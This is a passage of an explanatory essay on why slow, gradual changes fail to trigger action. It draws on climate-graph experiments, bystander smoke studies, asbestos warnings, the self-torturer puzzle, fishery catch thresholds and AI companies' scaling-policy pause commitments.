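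People who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' ratings overlapped a lot. People who saw only the lake record also perceived a larger change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures did.

Liu and colleagues ran a control experiment with 301 people to test whether viewers had missed the trend among the scattered temperature readings. They added a trend line to the temperature graph, but people who saw the lake record still gave higher ratings. Failure to see the rise therefore can't easily explain the whole gap. Some people probably saw the rise and thought it mattered less.

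The gap also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the average ratings were 6.7 for the temperature graphs and 7.8 for the freeze graphs. But the researchers chose those lakes because their freezing trends were especially strong, which may have favoured the freeze graphs.

### A jump that did not happen

Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no records make a steady change look sudden. In another experiment, they asked 392 people whether they could see a point where the data departed sharply from the usual pattern. Of those shown a lake record, 73 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of record with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a real jump. On average, people who reported a jump rated the impact of climate change at 7.65, and the rest rated it at 6.7.

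A mathematical model suggests why this happens. For each year in the lake record, the model calculates how likely the record would be if the chance of freezing had one value up to that year and another afterwards. The years that make the record most likely are the best candidates for a jump.

For temperatures, the model compares the average before a given year with the average after it, and allows for random variation around both. A run of warm winters could reflect a higher average or just chance, so the model attributes part of a gradual rise to random variation. A yes-or-no record has no separate allowance for variation, so a run of ice-free winters points more strongly to a change in the chance of freezing. When the researchers made the model assume that temperatures varied less than they really did, it found sharper jumps in the temperatures too.

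Liu and colleagues call this model optimal, but it allows only for sudden changes, so it has to place a jump somewhere. A model that also allowed for a steady decline might have identified one instead. The simulation helps explain the illusion, but it doesn't show that a careful reader should see a jump.

The lake graphs therefore raised concern partly by making people see something that hadn't happened. Nobody can say which group's ratings were more accurate, because there is no correct score for the harm to an imaginary town. A freeze record may describe some harms better than a temperature does, since skaters need ice. But whoever chooses the threshold also chooses when the change appears to happen. If software's share of a benefits office's decisions rises steadily from 10 to 90 per cent, a critic could chart whether software makes most of the decisions, which would show a sudden change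 halfway through. The supplier could instead chart whether a person is formally in charge, which would show no change at all.

A yes-or-no record also discards information. If the threshold is near the middle of the readings, an analyst needs about 16 per cent longer to detect a slow trend than with the full figures. If the threshold is far from the current readings, the record may show no change for years. An office would do better to publish the full figures as well.

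None of these experiments measured action. The participants spent about two minutes on the task and saw 80 years of data at once, whereas people living through a change see one year at a time. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a stronger impression would last or lead anyone to act.

### A room that fills with smoke

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

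If people in groups of three had behaved as people did alone, the chance that all three would stay silent would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2 per cent, so almost every group should have reported the smoke. The study had only eight groups, but the difference between the expected and actual reporting rates is very large.

The students may have been afraid of looking foolish, or taken the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Better evidence of danger would help people who have misjudged the risk, but people who are embarrassed also need to know that others will approve if they react. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* supports both explanations, describing how passive companions can lower a person's sense of risk or lead them to ignore their own judgement. It also cites a study in which experts relied less on other people's reactions than untrained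 participants did.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in 2017 to argue that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. In his view, people leave when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He expected every sign of approaching general intelligence to be open to argument, so people would keep waiting for agreement that never came.

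Yudkowsky also suggested a test for people who think they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of the danger and agrees that acting is right. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the danger is not holding them back.

Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, doubts that fire alarms work this way. She describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but the person surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people or alerting those who haven't seen the fire.

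Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she doesn't think it paralyses them. Normally one person asks about a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. She argues that concern about recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different sources) and the ozone layer grew similarly from a few worried people. But concern may take too long to build this way, as it did in the international response to Covid-19.

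Bystanders are also more willing to act in some real emergencies than the smoke experiment suggests. In video recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, at least one bystander did something to help in about nine out of ten cases. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present. But a slow change in who makes decisions is more like the smoke, because it is much harder to recognise as an emergency than a street fight.

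Grace's most useful point for slow changes is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do when it rings. Writing a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't make its author look frightened, and people who later follow it can say they are just following the rule. People can also commit themselves in advance, for example by saying they aren't worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings.

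### A century of warnings about asbestos

Institutions can wait much longer to act on a warning than students in a smoky room. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of such delays. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

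Deane's warning was in an official report, so the delay had little to do with a lack of warning. Asbestos was cheap and useful, the diseases it caused took decades to appear, and the people who profited from it seldom became ill.

The agency mostly chose warnings that had turned out to be right, so these histories can't show how often a warning deserves a response. A chapter of the 2013 volume addresses part of this problem. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms, and concluded that only four were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

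The share of all warnings that are false could be higher than four in 88. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms, which would probably not include a warning that everyone ignored and forgot. They also did not count unsettled cases as false, though some may turn out to be. Their result is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of needless precautions, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right.

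### When one more step always seems worth taking

The students could tell themselves that the smoke might be steam. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone who doesn't have that excuse. This person wears a device that passes an electric current through their body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Once a week, they may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but they can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, while the highest ones are agonising.

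Each week, taking the money seems sensible, because the person gains $10,000 and feels no difference. But someone who always reasons this way ends up in permanent agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start.

More information does not obviously help. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes a person who can compare the settings once a week and so knows how the start felt and how the end will feel, with nothing hidden or forgotten.

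The person prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice treats circular preferences like these as irrational. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman find that verdict unsatisfying on its own, because each preference seems ordinary.

Two other philosophers, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, proposed a solution that relies on records. Suppose the person tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes each one. They might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. The records would show a difference that the person can't feel. At some setting, the extra pain would no longer be worth the money.

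Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the person may care only about how they feel now, and that a similar puzzle arises even without uncertainty about where the extra harm starts to outweigh the gain. In their example, each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker may think that each cigarette is worth that chance, but that a lifetime of smoking is not worth near-certain cancer. Every choice is the same as the one before, so no record could show the smoker at which cigarette the balance changed.

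Their own solution relies on what they call vague projects, which have no exact point of completion or failure. Living without serious pain is one, because no single turn of the dial ruins it. A rational person has to take the steps necessary for the project, and so must stop somewhere, though no particular setting has to be the right place. They may also refuse a turn for the sake of the project, even if that turn looks worthwhile by itself.

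Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the puzzle may be a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet someone who keeps removing grains ends up without a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the claim about single grains must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Elson argues that it is false in the same way that every turn of the dial is worthwhile. If so, the standard theory never implied that the person should keep going.

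Elson illustrates this with a precise version of the puzzle. At setting k, the money is worth 5k units to the person and the pain subtracts about 1.333^k units. The table follows from those formulas.

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 40 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 60 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
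| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |

The best place to stop is setting 10. The next turn makes the person worse off, but only by about 0.9 units, which would be hard to notice. Once they reach setting 16, they are worse off than if they had never started.

Another objection, from *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), is that avoiding pain is a graded goal rather than a vague one, because less pain is always better and there is no fuzzy line between success and failure. On this view, each turn of the dial does a little harm, and the person should count it. This fits Elson's example well, but less well if the person is right that neighbouring settings feel exactly the same.

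Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree with their critics about why the person should stop, but both sides think it is reasonable to stop well before the agony. By Elson's figures, someone who stopped anywhere from setting 8 to 12 would get at least 88 per cent of the best possible result, so the exact stopping point may not matter much.

According to White (2017), the most common answer to the puzzle is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White finds both this answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. One difficulty is explaining why a person who has reached the chosen setting should keep to the plan when one more turn still looks worthwhile.

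A council that hands more of its benefits decisions to software each year could face the same difficulty. If it set a limit of 60 per cent, the supplier could ask what harm 61 per cent would do, and there might be no good answer. But the same could be true of 62 per cent the following year, so to keep any limit, the council would have to refuse an increase without being able to show that that particular increase was harmful.

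The puzzle shows that a slow loss can happen without any failure to notice. But it is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often real people go too far in this way. The self-torturer also can't undo a step, while a council often can.

### A fishing limit that falls with the stock

An action threshold is an indicator value, set in advance, that requires a specified response when it is reached. Some fisheries use them. The United States and Canada, for example, manage Pacific hake under a treaty whose default rule reduces the catch once the spawning stock falls below 40 per cent of its estimated unfished size. At 10 per cent, the rule allows no catch.

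The table shows a simplified rule of this kind for a stock that would weigh a million tonnes without fishing. Boats may normally catch 20 per cent of the stock a year, but that share falls in a straight line to zero as the stock shrinks from the upper threshold to the lower one.

| Stock, as a share of its unfished size | Share that boats may catch | Permitted catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 100,000 tonnes |
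| 40% | 20% | 80,000 tonnes |
| 30% | 13.3% | 40,000 tonnes |
| 20% | 6.7% | 13,300 tonnes |
| 10% | 0% | 0 tonnes |

When the stock shrinks from 40 to 30 per cent of its unfished size, the permitted catch halves. Officials don't have to decide each year whether a slightly larger catch would do any harm, and the self-torturer goes wrong by asking that kind of question. The rule also compares the stock with its unfished size rather than with last year's level, so the baseline doesn't automatically shrink with the stock.

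But scientists have to estimate both the present stock and its unfished size, and a revised estimate can change the permitted catch even if the number of fish hasn't changed. If they overestimate the present stock, the rule will allow too much fishing.

Officials may also ignore a rule when following it would cause economic harm. In 1989 Canadian scientists belatedly found that they had greatly overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland. The government's usual target for fishing would have allowed a catch of about 125,000 tonnes in the following season. The fisheries minister knew about the scientists' finding but set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, because a deeper cut would have eliminated many jobs. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

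A threshold therefore leads to action only if the people who can waive it choose to enforce it. At NASA, the manager who imposed a launch constraint because of the damaged O-rings could also waive it, and he did so for every later flight. This was part of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan describes.

### Promises to pause AI development

Several AI companies have adopted action thresholds for dangerous abilities in their models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

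The policy led Anthropic to act before it had proof of danger at least once. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones. But a company gives up much less by adding safeguards to a product than by stopping work on the next one.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said a company that fell behind would be less able to do useful safety research. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

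Chris Painter, of the evaluator METR, told *Time* magazine that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Regular reports can show that risk is rising, but the company still has to decide each time whether the rise justifies stopping. Like the self-torturer, the company could decide each time that one more step was worthwhile.

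Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable, because a company that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantages and may not make anyone safer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a commitment that a company drops when competition makes it hard to keep gives little protection in the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already included a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

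Fisheries face the same problem, since if only one boat stops fishing, it leaves more fish for the others. A catch limit can work because a government applies it to every boat and punishes those that break it. Each AI company wrote its own thresholds and can change them. The employees who called for tools to pace AI development were asking for something closer to a catch limit.

These policies also concern what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon, rather than how much people depend on it. A benefits office could use its yearly drill to set a threshold for its own dependence. If staff without the software cleared less than 80 per cent of the cases they cleared in the first year's drill, the office would have to stop automating new kinds of decision until they passed again. The 80 per cent figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the council could agree on it before anyone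 knew when it would be inconvenient. An outside inspector would need to run the drill and have sole power to lift the freeze, because the council saves money each time it automates another task.
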